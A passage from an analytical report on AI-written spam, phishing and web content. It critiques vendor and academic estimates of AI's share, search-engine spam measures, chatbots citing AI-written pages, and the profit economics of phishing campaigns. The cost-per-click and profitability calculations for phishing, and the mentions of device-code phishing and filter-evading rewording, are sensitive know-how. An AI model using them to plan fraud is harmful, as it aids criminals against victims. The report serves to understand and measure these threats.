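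If the same detector flags only 80 emails out of 1,000, the true share is 4 per cent, half the flagged share, and 48 of the 80 flags are mistakes. Estimates of low shares are also much more sensitive to an error in the false-positive rate. If the real rate were 7 per cent instead of 5, the first estimate would fall only from 48 to 47 per cent, but the second would fall from 4 per cent to about 1.4. For the same reason, an estimate of 14 per cent for business email compromise depends more on good calibration than an estimate of 51 per cent for spam.

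Calibration like that of Hao and colleagues supplies both rates in the formula, but other studies have only one. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates how many scientific papers were written by language models, takes its false-positive rate from papers of 2020 to 2022 and assumes that the detector misses no AI-written papers. If it does miss some, the estimate is too low. Omitting the correction can be worse. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an uncorrected detector put the AI share of web pages well above the corrected estimate even for the years before commercial language models, when there was little AI text to find.

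The formula cannot make up for a bad detector, and we can learn almost nothing about the true share from a weak detector's very low count. If the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative result, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker of chatbot conversations that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no calculation can recover the true share from that.

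The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same, which gets harder to defend as the 2022 emails get older. People may have picked up phrases from chatbots, in which case a detector will wrongly flag more human writing and the estimate will be too high. Newer models may write more like people, in which case the detector will miss more AI text and the estimate will be too low. Sublime Security, an email-security company, quotes a warning that reliable detection of AI text "may be fundamentally impossible" as models improve. If so, the true-positive rate would fall towards the false-positive rate, the formula's denominator would approach zero, and a tiny error in either rate could greatly change the estimate.

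### Better English, the same tricks

Spammers use language models much more than people who commit business email compromise do. To explain the difference, Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* points to the precision of business email compromise, which typically targets one senior person, such as a finance chief. Asaf Cidon, a co-author from Columbia, says in CybersecAsia that such emails need careful tailoring to the victim's context and that people still write the vast majority of them.

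Volume probably matters too, because a tool that endlessly rewords messages helps someone who sends a million of them much more than someone who writes ten emails a week and saves perhaps an hour. Messages like "Are you at your desk?" are also too short for a detector to classify reliably, so some AI use may go undetected.

Lack of ability is a less convincing explanation, since small models wrote thousands of individual emails in Braunschweig. Criminals do not seem to do this much. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares model-written test emails with real ones from the collection of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body. Language models classified 3,937 of 6,000 sampled emails as spear phishing, and two people who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 99 per cent of them. The real spear-phishing emails scored 8.6 per cent for personalisation, while those that models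 wrote from social media profiles scored between 75 and 92 per cent. The classification evidently did not require a spear-phishing email to be built on facts about its recipient. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that phishing frequently uses job roles and social media activity, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.6 per cent score.

Attackers seem to use the models mostly to polish their emails. In the Barracuda data, AI-written emails were more formal than human ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but no more urgent. The data also included spam emails that were evidently the same message in different words.

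Barracuda likens this rewording to A/B testing, in which marketers send two versions of an advertisement and keep the one that gets more clicks. The variants show that someone reworded the message, but not that anyone compared the results. A spammer might reword a message only to stop a filter recognising it. The lead author, Wei Hao, made a more modest claim to Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers mainly use AI to get past spam filters and reduce errors.

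If a person drafts a scam and asks a chatbot to correct the English, a detector may well count the result as AI-written. The 51 per cent therefore measures wording that a model produced, and is weak evidence of who thought up the fraud.

The types of fraud have changed less than the way the emails are written. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) sorted a long-running public collection of phishing emails by theme. In every year from 2015 to 2025, the most common theme was a supposed problem with an account, and the most common request was to click a link.

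### Where 82 per cent and 4 per cent come from

KnowBe4 (2025), a company that sells security training and an email filter, reported that 82.6 per cent of the phishing emails it analysed between September 2024 and February 2025 "exhibited some use of AI". The emails came from its own filter, which customers typically add behind an existing one, so the sample leans towards attacks that other products miss.

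"Some use of AI" covers much more than AI-written text. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) mentions a ransomware email whose attachment contained AI-generated filler to confuse security scanners. Such an email could count as using AI even if a person wrote the message. The company does not explain what it counted, how it detected AI or how often its detection was wrong.

The report's treatment of "polymorphic" campaigns, which send many emails that differ only slightly, adds to the doubt. KnowBe4 reports that 90.9 per cent of these emails used AI, but its examples are subject lines such as "United Health Care" followed by random characters, which a few lines of ordinary code can produce. If KnowBe4 took such variation as a sign of AI, its total includes many emails written without a language model.

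Later sources have repeated the number without its qualifications, so the various figures of around 80 per cent are not separate measurements. *SoK* (2025), an academic survey of AI-written phishing, cites KnowBe4 as saying that 82 per cent of phishing emails involve large language models, but KnowBe4 did not say that. The software company Kaseya cited "industry research" for a figure of 83 per cent, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026), and that may be the same number rounded. The EU's cybersecurity agency, as quoted by the email company AutoSPF, wrote that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up over 80 per cent of social engineering worldwide, which suggests that the agency was passing on somebody else's count.

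Hoxhunt, which also sells training, is at the other extreme. Baker and Cartier (2026) write in *Phishing Trends Report* that AI-generated emails made up under 5 per cent of attacks on the company's customers in each of the first eleven months of 2025. The share jumped from 4 per cent in November to 56 per cent in December, then fell to 40 per cent in January 2026.

Hoxhunt studies phishing that employees reported after it got past the filters. Its analysts looked for visible clues and traces in the code, such as emojis beside the requested action, coloured boxes with a thick left border, polished grammar, and hidden labels like "Main Content". They did not use a calibrated detector to measure the wording. A plain email that a model wrote well would have few of the clues, so the low figure for most of 2025 could be a large undercount. Some human-made emails could also be misclassified, because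 web designers use rounded buttons and label their code too.

It seems more likely that a few large campaigns, or one popular phishing kit, spread the same AI-made template to many inboxes over Christmas than that criminals all took up AI at once. Hoxhunt's description of mass campaigns with common design features is consistent with this. The November sample was also smaller than the later ones, though Hoxhunt says the November result matched earlier months. The company does not give the sample sizes. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* mentions 50 million attacks and simulations, but that figure covers the whole report.

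Two more vendors have published figures. VIPRE's *Email Threat Trends Report* (2025) calls 57 per cent of its sample of business email compromise AI-generated in the third quarter of 2025, only months after Hao and colleagues estimated 14 per cent. Use may have grown quickly, but VIPRE describes no detector, and its report gives inconsistent figures for the share of these emails that impersonate someone, with 63 per cent in the text and 70 per cent in the chart. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024), which the company later updated, found that language models wrote at most 10 per cent of emails in any month up to March 2025. Mimecast trained a detector on 70,000 human emails and 17,000 from five language models, then applied it to 2,000 emails a month. But it included harmless emails as well as malicious ones, and it gives no error rates.

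| Publisher | AI share | Which emails | How it recognised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | At least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise (April 2025) | Emails that Barracuda detected | Text detectors calibrated on emails from before ChatGPT |
| KnowBe4 | 82.6% (September 2024 to February 2025) | Phishing that its filter detected | Not explained |
| Baker and Cartier | Under 5% for most of 2025, 56% in December, 40% in January | Phishing that employees reported | Clues in the design, wording and code |
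| VIPRE | 57% (third quarter of 2025) | A sample of business email compromise | Not explained |
| Mimecast | Up to 10% in a month (to March 2025) | Harmless and malicious emails | Text detector without published error rates |

All five companies sell protection against spam and phishing, but few others see as much of it. Barracuda worked with university researchers, and they published their method at an academic conference, whereas KnowBe4 and VIPRE give percentages that readers must take on trust. Hoxhunt deserves some credit for reporting low figures through most of 2025, in contrast to what it called "hyped-up marketing campaigns".

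### What companies can see of criminals at work

Counting emails is one way to learn about criminals' use of AI, and catching them using it is another. What a company can catch depends on which parts of their activity it can see.

Chatbot makers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can examine the requests sent to their models. They can spot an account that asks for fake bank notices in six languages, which no email filter could do. They usually cannot tell whether the user sent the notices or whether anyone paid. They also cannot see what a criminal does with a model downloaded and run privately, as the Braunschweig researchers did to imitate a criminal. Their threat reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how common it is. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and these tend to show the company stopping someone. ITPro mentions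 a report from Google that hackers were trying to use its Gemini model to improve their attacks, but those attempts may have failed.

Microsoft runs both AI and email services, so it can see more stages of an attack. Sublime Security summarises a case that Microsoft published in September 2025, of a campaign to steal passwords from American organisations using malicious code hidden in an image file. Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI tool for security staff, classified the code as written by a language model because it had overly descriptive names and a needlessly elaborate structure. The case is good evidence of AI use in a real attack, though it also advertises a Microsoft product. Because the signs were in the code, a detector that checks only the text of emails might have labelled the attack as human-written.

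*Phishing enters automation era* (Axios, 2026) reports that Huntress, a security company that responds to break-ins, observed 1,380 per cent more "device-code" phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. In device-code phishing, the victim enters a code on a genuine login page, which gives the attacker's device access to the account. The increase is nearly fifteenfold, but the starting number may have been small. The figure also covers only one technique, which criminals can automate with ordinary software whether or not a model writes the emails.

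### Do more attacks arrive?

The APWG has counted phishing websites for years, so its figures are useful for comparing periods before and after AI-written email became common. It recorded 1.07 million in the last quarter of 2023. The count fell to 877,536 in the second quarter of 2024 and recovered to 1,003,924 in the first quarter of 2025, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2025* (2025). There were thus slightly fewer phishing websites in early 2025 than in late 2023, although the AI share of spam in Barracuda's data rose sharply between those dates.

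More recent counts are higher. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 425,808 attacks for June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023. But April 2023 had 597,789, almost a year before the jump in AI-written spam, so attack numbers also rise and fall for reasons other than whether people or AI write the emails.

The APWG received reports of 81,710 phishing email campaigns in the third quarter of 2025, 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and 83,951 in the second. Some of these changes may only reflect what people manage to report. The APWG warns that mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding suspicious emails to it, because the systems treat the forwarded message as harmful.

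Vendors' counts need the same care. VIPRE announced a 13 per cent rise in malicious email in a year, but it calculated that figure from all the spam it detected, which rose from about 208 million messages to 234 million. Advertising grew from 34 to 60 per cent of spam, while phishing, scams and malware together fell from 66 to 38 per cent. If those shares apply to all the spam detected, dangerous emails dropped from roughly 137 million to 89 million, although phishing on its own rose by more than a quarter.

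*AI-Powered Phishing Accelerated to One Attack Every 19 Seconds in 2025* (Apostol, 2026) cites another count, by a company that detected one malicious email every 19 seconds in 2025, up from one every 42 seconds in 2024. The rate more than doubled, but it depends on how many inboxes the company monitored. The headline describes the attacks as AI-powered, but the figure covers malicious emails in general. The article also reports that 82 per cent of malicious files were unique, which is easy to confuse with KnowBe4's figure.

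Phishing may well have increased in 2026, but none of these counts show how much of the increase AI caused. Cheaper phishing kits or a new trick like the device-code attack would also raise the counts.

### Do more people lose money?

Official fraud statistics usually come from victims' complaints, and victims seldom know whether a person or a model wrote the email that deceived them. A count of complaints that mention AI would therefore mostly include cases where the victim noticed it, such as a cloned voice or a fake video. It would miss well-written fake invoices, and would miss more of them as the writing improved. The count could also rise simply because more people had learned to suspect AI.

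The best-known single loss involved video. In 2024 the British engineering firm Arup lost about £20 million after criminals used pre-recorded deepfakes of senior finance staff in an online meeting, as KnowBe4 recounts. The invitation came by email, but the deepfakes made the fraud convincing. Cidon told Shein that AI-written spam is no great cause for concern as long as it remains text, but that he fears cheap voice cloning will make impersonation much more effective.

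Baker and Cartier quote an IBM estimate that a data breach that begins with phishing costs $4.88 million on average. That average covers only organisations that suffered a breach, so it does not show whether more organisations are being breached or what part AI played.

To link losses to AI-written text, researchers would need to run a calibrated detector on the emails that led to payments. Hao and colleagues had such a detector, but they used it on emails that Barracuda had identified as spam or attacks, many of which probably never reached anyone who could have paid.

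## AI-written pages in search results

A language model can write a web page as cheaply as an email, and the page can earn advertising money for as long as people keep finding it. Many people therefore fear that AI-written spam is taking over search results. Four quantities determine whether it is: how many AI-written pages people publish, how many of those a search engine indexes (stores in the database it searches), how many it ranks near the top, and how many visits they get. Researchers have measured publication several times and ranking occasionally. Indexing and visits are largely unknown to outsiders, because search engines and website owners hold the records.

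### How much of the web is AI-written

The highest recent estimate is for new articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, analyses 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite took the articles from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and averaged the results of three commercial AI detectors. The share of articles that were mostly AI-generated reached 35.9 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's release, has stayed near half since early 2025, and was 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

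Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the articles from before ChatGPT, so detector error cannot explain much of this. The choice of articles might explain more, because Graphite used only pages whose code labels them as articles. Website owners often add that label to help search engines, so the sample may over-represent owners who want search traffic. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block Common Crawl.

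Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages from the Internet Archive by the date the archive first saved them. By mid-2025, a detector classified about 35 per cent of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The researchers tested only the longest paragraph of each page and excluded pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

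The share of AI-written pages should be lower among all pages than among new ones, because many pages predate ChatGPT. In a study for the Pew Research Center, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI writing in 10 per cent of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. The share was 35 per cent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But Pew reports in its methodology that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and these may not be typical.

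A month later, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 24 per cent of pages across all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Among English pages, the share was 32.8 per cent, more than three times Pew's figure, although both studies used Common Crawl and the same free detector, Open Pangram. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of pages. The larger study excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, while Pew mentions no minimum length. The larger study also used a second detector for English and corrected for both detectors' errors, including AI-written pages they had missed, whereas Pew reported the share its detector flagged.

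| Study | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |

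The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles stopped growing in early 2025. But the AI share of all pages grew faster after January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. As new pages gradually replace old ones, the share among all pages can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off, but it would not normally rise faster. Perhaps AI writing has spread to pages that Graphite left out, such as company and product pages, or owners have used AI to rewrite existing pages.

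### Counting sites instead of pages

A site that publishes almost nothing but AI text is more likely to be spam than a single AI-edited page. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes software that applies a free detector to 15 pages from each site to decide whether most of the site's text is AI-written. It wrongly labelled only 0.12 per cent of sites archived in 2014, well before ChatGPT, as mostly AI-written. Of the sites in Common Crawl that first appeared in late 2022, 2.0 per cent were mostly AI-written. The share rose to 25.0 per cent for sites that first appeared in the first half of 2025 and was 20.9 per cent for those from early 2026.

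The apparent fall may only mean that the detector has stopped working on newer models. In September 2026 the researchers made 67 sites with the latest version of a commercial AI website builder, and the detector did not recognise any of them. They therefore call their figures lower bounds.

Nearly 80 per cent of the mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Many belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics. But 18 sites shared one advertising account and had together published over 290,000 posts. Each of these sites covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author. Another 32 sites carried no advertisements and apparently existed to hold paid links that would raise other sites in search rankings.

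NewsGuard counts only sites that look like news. Its *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages as of March 2026. To qualify, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI-written material without significant human oversight, look as if people write it, and not clearly disclose its use of AI. Many of these sites get their income from automated advertising, which places well-known brands' ads on them without the brands' knowledge.

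According to The Decoder, NewsGuard's count doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to about 3,000 means an average increase of only about 125 a month, so either these sites multiplied faster towards the end or NewsGuard got better at finding them. The second is quite possible, since NewsGuard (2026) had just started using detection software from Pangram Labs. NewsGuard sells the resulting list to advertisers and platforms.

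NewsGuard's count is almost certainly far below the true total. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a separate count of more than 15,000 sites in French alone. The two counts may use different criteria, but when investigators have to find each site, the length of their list depends mostly on how much they search.

*That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media acquired ailing news sites and turned them into AI-powered content mills. An old news site already has regular readers and links from other sites, which help it rank higher in search results than a new site. The company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after an investigation by Futurism.

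### Product reviews before the AI boom

Search results had a spam problem before language models could have caused it. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) spent a year tracking the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader clicks one and buys something.

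Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text. All three search engines let through large spam campaigns, and changes to Google's ranking system reduced the spam only temporarily.

The study cannot show how far AI is responsible for this, because it measured links, optimisation and features of the text, not who wrote it. A person paid by the page can produce the same thin, repetitive review as a model, and affiliate spam was an established business before ChatGPT came out. Product reviews attract more of this spam than most subjects because their readers are about to spend money, so the results do not describe search as a whole.

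### How often AI-written pages rank

Later studies have looked for AI text in search results directly, but they used different queries, so they do not show whether results have got worse since. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, a study by the agency Graphite, covers articles from the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. A detector classified 14 per cent of the articles as AI-generated, but only 7 per cent of those in first place. The share would be about the same at every position if Google ranked AI-written and human-written articles alike.

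These figures are probably too high. Graphite gives the detector's false-positive rate as 4.2 per cent and its false-negative rate as 0.6 per cent. The correction explained earlier for emails lowers the overall share to about 10 per cent and the first-place share to about 3 per cent.

Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan tested Bing with 10,000 "how to" questions taken from wikiHow article titles. For 43.8 per cent of the questions, at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly AI-written site. The share of all results was much lower. The software identified 2,470 of these sites, and each appeared about six times, for a total of roughly 15,000 appearances among up to 200,000 results, or 7.5 per cent. However, the software could classify less than a third of the sites in the results. Among results from the sites it could classify, the share was about 14 per cent.

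Bing ranked the AI-written sites only slightly lower than other sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. Google may be better at demoting such pages, but the two studies also used different queries and detectors, and Graphite classified articles while He and Govindan classified whole sites.

About two-thirds of the AI-written sites in Bing's results had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some of these addresses had been unused or abandoned. CGS.org, for example, had belonged to a non-profit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later hosted blog posts on topics from weather to tattoos. Other sites had stayed in operation but apparently switched to AI-written content. One published car-maintenance guides that each began with a leftover piece of formatting code, which a chatbot had almost certainly produced.

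### Half of new articles, a seventh of the results

Graphite reports that AI-written articles make up half of new articles but only 14 per cent of ranked ones, and concludes that they do badly in search. They probably do, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because search results include articles of every age, and some, such as those from 2015, were published before language models could write articles.

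It is fairer to compare the ranked articles with all existing pages. If the AI share of English-only pages grew steadily between the dates that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports, it was about 20 per cent in June 2025, compared with 14 per cent of the ranked articles, or 10 per cent after correction. This gap may partly reflect the inclusion in the 20 per cent of pages that people wrote and AI only edited. The lower AI share in the top positions is better evidence that AI-written articles rank badly, though Google may be favouring older or more reputable sites rather than human authorship.

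Even a large difference between AI's share of all pages and its share of top results would not be surprising, because the number of pages can grow while the number of top positions stays the same. Suppose 1,000 pages explain how to remove a wine stain, and AI wrote 500 of them, including one in the top ten. If spammers publish another 500 AI-written pages that nobody links to, AI's share of the pages will rise from half to two-thirds, but the top ten may not change.

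Search engines have long used links to judge a page's importance. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* sorted websites by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the other sites that link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages from the best-connected sites, such as Harvard and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected, which include personal sites and small businesses. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of web address. A search engine that favours well-connected sites will therefore show a smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole contains, even if it doesn't try to detect such text. This protection is weaker in data voids, where few relevant pages exist, such as searches for how to repair an obscure model of pump.

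None of these studies measured how many people visit AI-written pages. Graphite suspects that these pages get less traffic than human-written ones, and suggests that the AI share of new articles levelled off because publishers noticed that AI-written articles rank poorly. Neither idea has been tested. According to He and Govindan, mostly AI-written sites seldom offer subscriptions or newsletters, which suggests that their owners hope to earn money from one-time visitors.

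### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

Google does not ban AI-written pages, but its spam policy forbids "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The policy applies "no matter how it's created", so it also covers pages written by hand. Google's examples include using generative AI to make many pages that add nothing for users, and copying or translating other people's pages and stitching them together. A plumber can use a chatbot to describe a repair service without breaking the rule.

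This standard makes sense, but a site's purpose and value are hard to judge from outside. The site with thousands of posts about eggs looks like a clear violation, but its owner could claim the posts help cooks. Google's automated systems must infer purpose from signs such as repetition and the number of pages. A separate rule against "expired domain abuse" covers people who buy an abandoned web address and reuse it mainly to manipulate rankings, as someone may have done with CGS.org.

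Google announced both rules in March 2024, along with changes to its ranking system that it expected to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40 per cent. The next month it put the reduction at 45 per cent. Google did not publish the pages it had counted or its test for low quality, so others cannot repeat the calculation. The figure does not separate AI-written pages from others.

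Since then, Google has continued to release "spam updates", which are changes to its systems for detecting spam. It released three between March and August 2026:

- The March update began on the 24th and took less than a day, according to Google's status page.
- The June update ran from the 24th to the 26th. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) reports that it seemed more widespread than usual, though Google called it "a normal spam update".
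- The August update ran from the 18th to the 21st. Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) notes that Google announced no new spam policies with it.

These announcements give dates but not how many sites lost their rankings or how many of those used AI. An outsider could run the same searches before and after an update to see which pages had dropped, but could not easily tell whether Google had classified a page as spam or had found a better one. Complaints from website owners are also poor evidence, because owners who lose traffic are more likely to speak up than those who gain it.

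### Whether AI-written pages are worse

A Google spokesperson told Axios that many AI-written pages are not spam. People may use a model to translate a page or correct its grammar, and two of the studies above would count the result as AI-written. DeGenTWeb is better at excluding such pages. It rarely labelled sites as mostly AI-written in a test where models polished the text of 328 human-written sites.

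The evidence on quality is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues compared the AI share of each month's new pages with the rate of false statements in them. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.27), although most American adults they surveyed believed that AI text was making false information more common. The comparison covers only 33 months, so it could miss a real effect. An average over all new pages would also be a poor measure of the worst pages, such as those on the content farms that NewsGuard identifies as frequent sources of false claims about health and politics.

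AI-written pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment and were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning. The absolute difference in similarity was small, though, with scores of 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical. A user who finds roughly the same positive advice in three results learns less than they would from three independent sources, even if all the advice is correct.

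### AI answers that cite AI-written pages

A chatbot that searches the web can also find AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Their program could read 19,154 of the 26,266 pages that the chatbots cited, and the detector Pangram classified about 16 per cent of those as AI-generated.

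| Chatbot | Cited pages classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

ChatGPT's figure is a share of all the pages it cited, including those the program could not read, so it is too low to compare directly with the overall 16 per cent. Pangram may also have missed many AI-written pages, since in one check it failed to flag 31 per cent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

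Graphite found a higher share for two of the same chatbots, with AI-generated text in 18 per cent of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. But it counted only articles and lists, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos counted all kinds of pages, including many from government sites and Wikipedia. The 25 most-cited websites in their audit supplied 23.8 per cent of all citations but only 2.9 per cent of the AI-generated pages.

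Copilot's high share may be related to Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, which hardly demoted AI-written sites in the test by He and Govindan, but neither study tested this connection. Allaham and Diakopoulos also did not check whether the AI-written pages were wrong or whether the chatbots repeated any errors. As in the experiments with planted articles, a chatbot may cite a page without using its claims.

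## Cost calculations: when cheaper text makes an attack pay

Language models write much of today's spam and many new web pages, but spammers and fraudsters do not publish their accounts. We can still estimate when cheaper text would make an attack pay, because the attacker's profit depends on a few quantities, some of which researchers have measured:

profit = messages sent × delivery rate × click rate × share of clicks that yield money × gain per victim − costs

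Suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 emails and 9,000 arrive. If 5 per cent of the recipients click, 2 per cent of those who click lose money and the average loss is $100, the fraudster takes $900 from nine victims. A campaign that cost $300 would make a profit of $600. Halving the number of emails sent, the delivery rate, the click rate, the share of clickers who lose money or the average loss would halve the income, however little the text cost.

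| Term | What a language model can change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The time each individual email takes | How many addresses the attacker has |
| Delivery | Wording that a filter might recognise | Blocked domains and sending computers |
| Clicks | Fluency and details about the recipient | How often people read their email |
| Clicks that yield money | Replies to a hesitant victim | Extra login checks and bank controls |
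| Gain | Which people the attacker picks | How much money the victim can reach |
| Costs | Research, writing and translation | Domains, use of stolen accounts, moving the money |

Heiding and colleagues estimate that filters start to flag a domain after about 100 emails and that a new domain costs about $1, which adds a cent to each email. For their trial, they also had to prepare new domains by exchanging a few harmless messages with their own accounts.

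Criminals still have work to do after stealing a password. Microsoft describes criminals who use a victim's account to change inbox rules, join existing email threads and tamper with login checks. They then have to move the money, often through "money mules", people who pass on stolen funds for them. Storm-2502, a group that Microsoft tracks, launders money internationally and manages mules in the United States. A model that only writes emails does none of this, although AI agents may take over some of the computer work.

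### What a click cost in Braunschweig

In the Braunschweig trial, the models' personalised emails cost about $0.03 each and 10.4 per cent of recipients clicked, so each click cost about $0.29. The human writer spent seven minutes on each email, and 24.2 per cent of recipients clicked. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each of those emails cost $3.50 and each click about $14.50.

A lower wage narrows the gap. At $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues give as the global average, a click on a handwritten email would cost about $1.08. The human writer would have to earn less than 60 cents an hour to match the models' cost per click.

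These figures leave out some costs. Czybik and colleagues calculated the cost of three cents per email from $120 for 4,010 emails, but their introduction gives a budget of $150 for 3,310, which would raise the cost of a click to about $0.44. The university's filter also let every email through. If a filter stopped nine out of ten emails, each click would cost ten times as much, whoever wrote them.

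A fraudster could also send everyone the same generic email for almost nothing. Among comparable people, 5.9 per cent clicked on generic emails, so personalisation gained 4.5 extra clicks per 100 recipients, at about $0.67 each. Allowing for chance in the two click rates, that cost could be anywhere from about $0.44 to $1.30. Personalisation pays only if the average click is worth more than an extra click costs.

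### When a human writer earns more

An attacker with plenty of addresses can choose the method with the lowest cost per click, but one with a short list of targets needs to earn as much as possible from each person and may do better with a human writer.

For every 100 recipients, the handwritten emails brought about 14 more clicks than the models' emails and cost $347 more, with labour at $30 an hour. The handwritten emails would therefore be more profitable if a click were worth at least $25 on average. If each victim lost $136, as Heiding and colleagues assume, more than 18 per cent of clicks would have to yield money to reach that average. With labour at $2.25 an hour, just over 1 per cent would be enough.

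The amount stolen in each successful fraud matters even more than the writer's wage. If the fraud were a fake invoice for $50,000, one payment for every 2,000 clicks would justify paying a human writer $30 an hour. This may help explain why Hao and colleagues found much less AI-written text in business email compromise than in spam.

The $25 threshold is rough, because the click rate for human-written emails comes from one expert's 99 emails. If the true rate were 17 per cent, near the bottom of the confidence interval, the threshold would be about $50. The calculation also assumes that a click on either kind of email is equally likely to yield money. If human-written emails attracted victims who were more trusting, the threshold would be lower.

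### One purchase from 12 million emails

The trials with phishing emails did not measure what people did after clicking. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this for real spam campaigns. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails so that they led to harmless copies of the advertised websites.

One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The other two, one disguised as a postcard and the other as an April Fool's joke, tried to get people to run a malicious program, which the researchers replaced with a harmless one. They counted a visit to the pharmacy's purchase page as a purchase but did not collect card details.

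| Campaign | Emails sent | Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | Visits | Purchases or program runs | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 347.6 million | 82.7 million | 10,522 | 28 | 0.27% |
| Postcard | 83.7 million | 21.1 million | 3,827 | 316 | 8.3% |
| April Fool | 40.1 million | 10.1 million | 2,721 | 225 | 8.3% |

Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers could buy delivery for under $80 per million emails. At $80, the pharmacy campaign would have cost about $27,800, or nearly $1,000 per purchase, so it was probably profitable only for someone who could send the emails more cheaply, such as the network's owner. Buytaert's blog post *Spamalytics* repeats a BBC report that big spam networks took in more than $3.5 million a year before costs.

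Researching each recipient would have been far too expensive for Storm. At three cents an email, the text alone would have cost over $10 million, or about $370,000 per purchase. A bulk spammer can instead have a model write a few hundred versions of one message, but Storm already varied its emails automatically with templates and word lists.

A model could still help such a spammer by getting more emails past filters. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about seven in every 100,000 pharmacy emails into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. If better wording had doubled the share Gmail let through, sales to Gmail users might have doubled at almost no extra cost. But about three-quarters of the pharmacy emails never reached a filter that checks the text, because of problems such as dead addresses and blacklisted computers. Filters have also changed a lot since 2008.

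The last column of the table shows that whether an attack pays depends heavily on what the attacker wants people to do after they click. If 0.27 per cent of clicks yielded $136 each, a click would be worth about 36 cents, and personalising emails as in Braunschweig would lose money. At 8.3 per cent, a click would be worth about $11 and personalisation would easily pay. But 8.3 per cent is probably too high for most frauds, because running a program does not in itself give the attacker any money.

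### The profit model of Heiding and colleagues

Heiding and colleagues used the click rates from their trial with 101 volunteers to estimate what a phisher would earn per hour. They multiply the click rate by the share of clicks that yield money and the gain per victim, then subtract fixed costs and the wage the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job. A negative result means the job would pay better.

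The $136 gain comes from industry estimates. The three rates used for the share of clicks that yield money are borrowed from online marketing: 0.6 per cent (real estate), 2.35 per cent (the median across industries) and 7.9 per cent (food and drink). The table shows the results for the middle rate.

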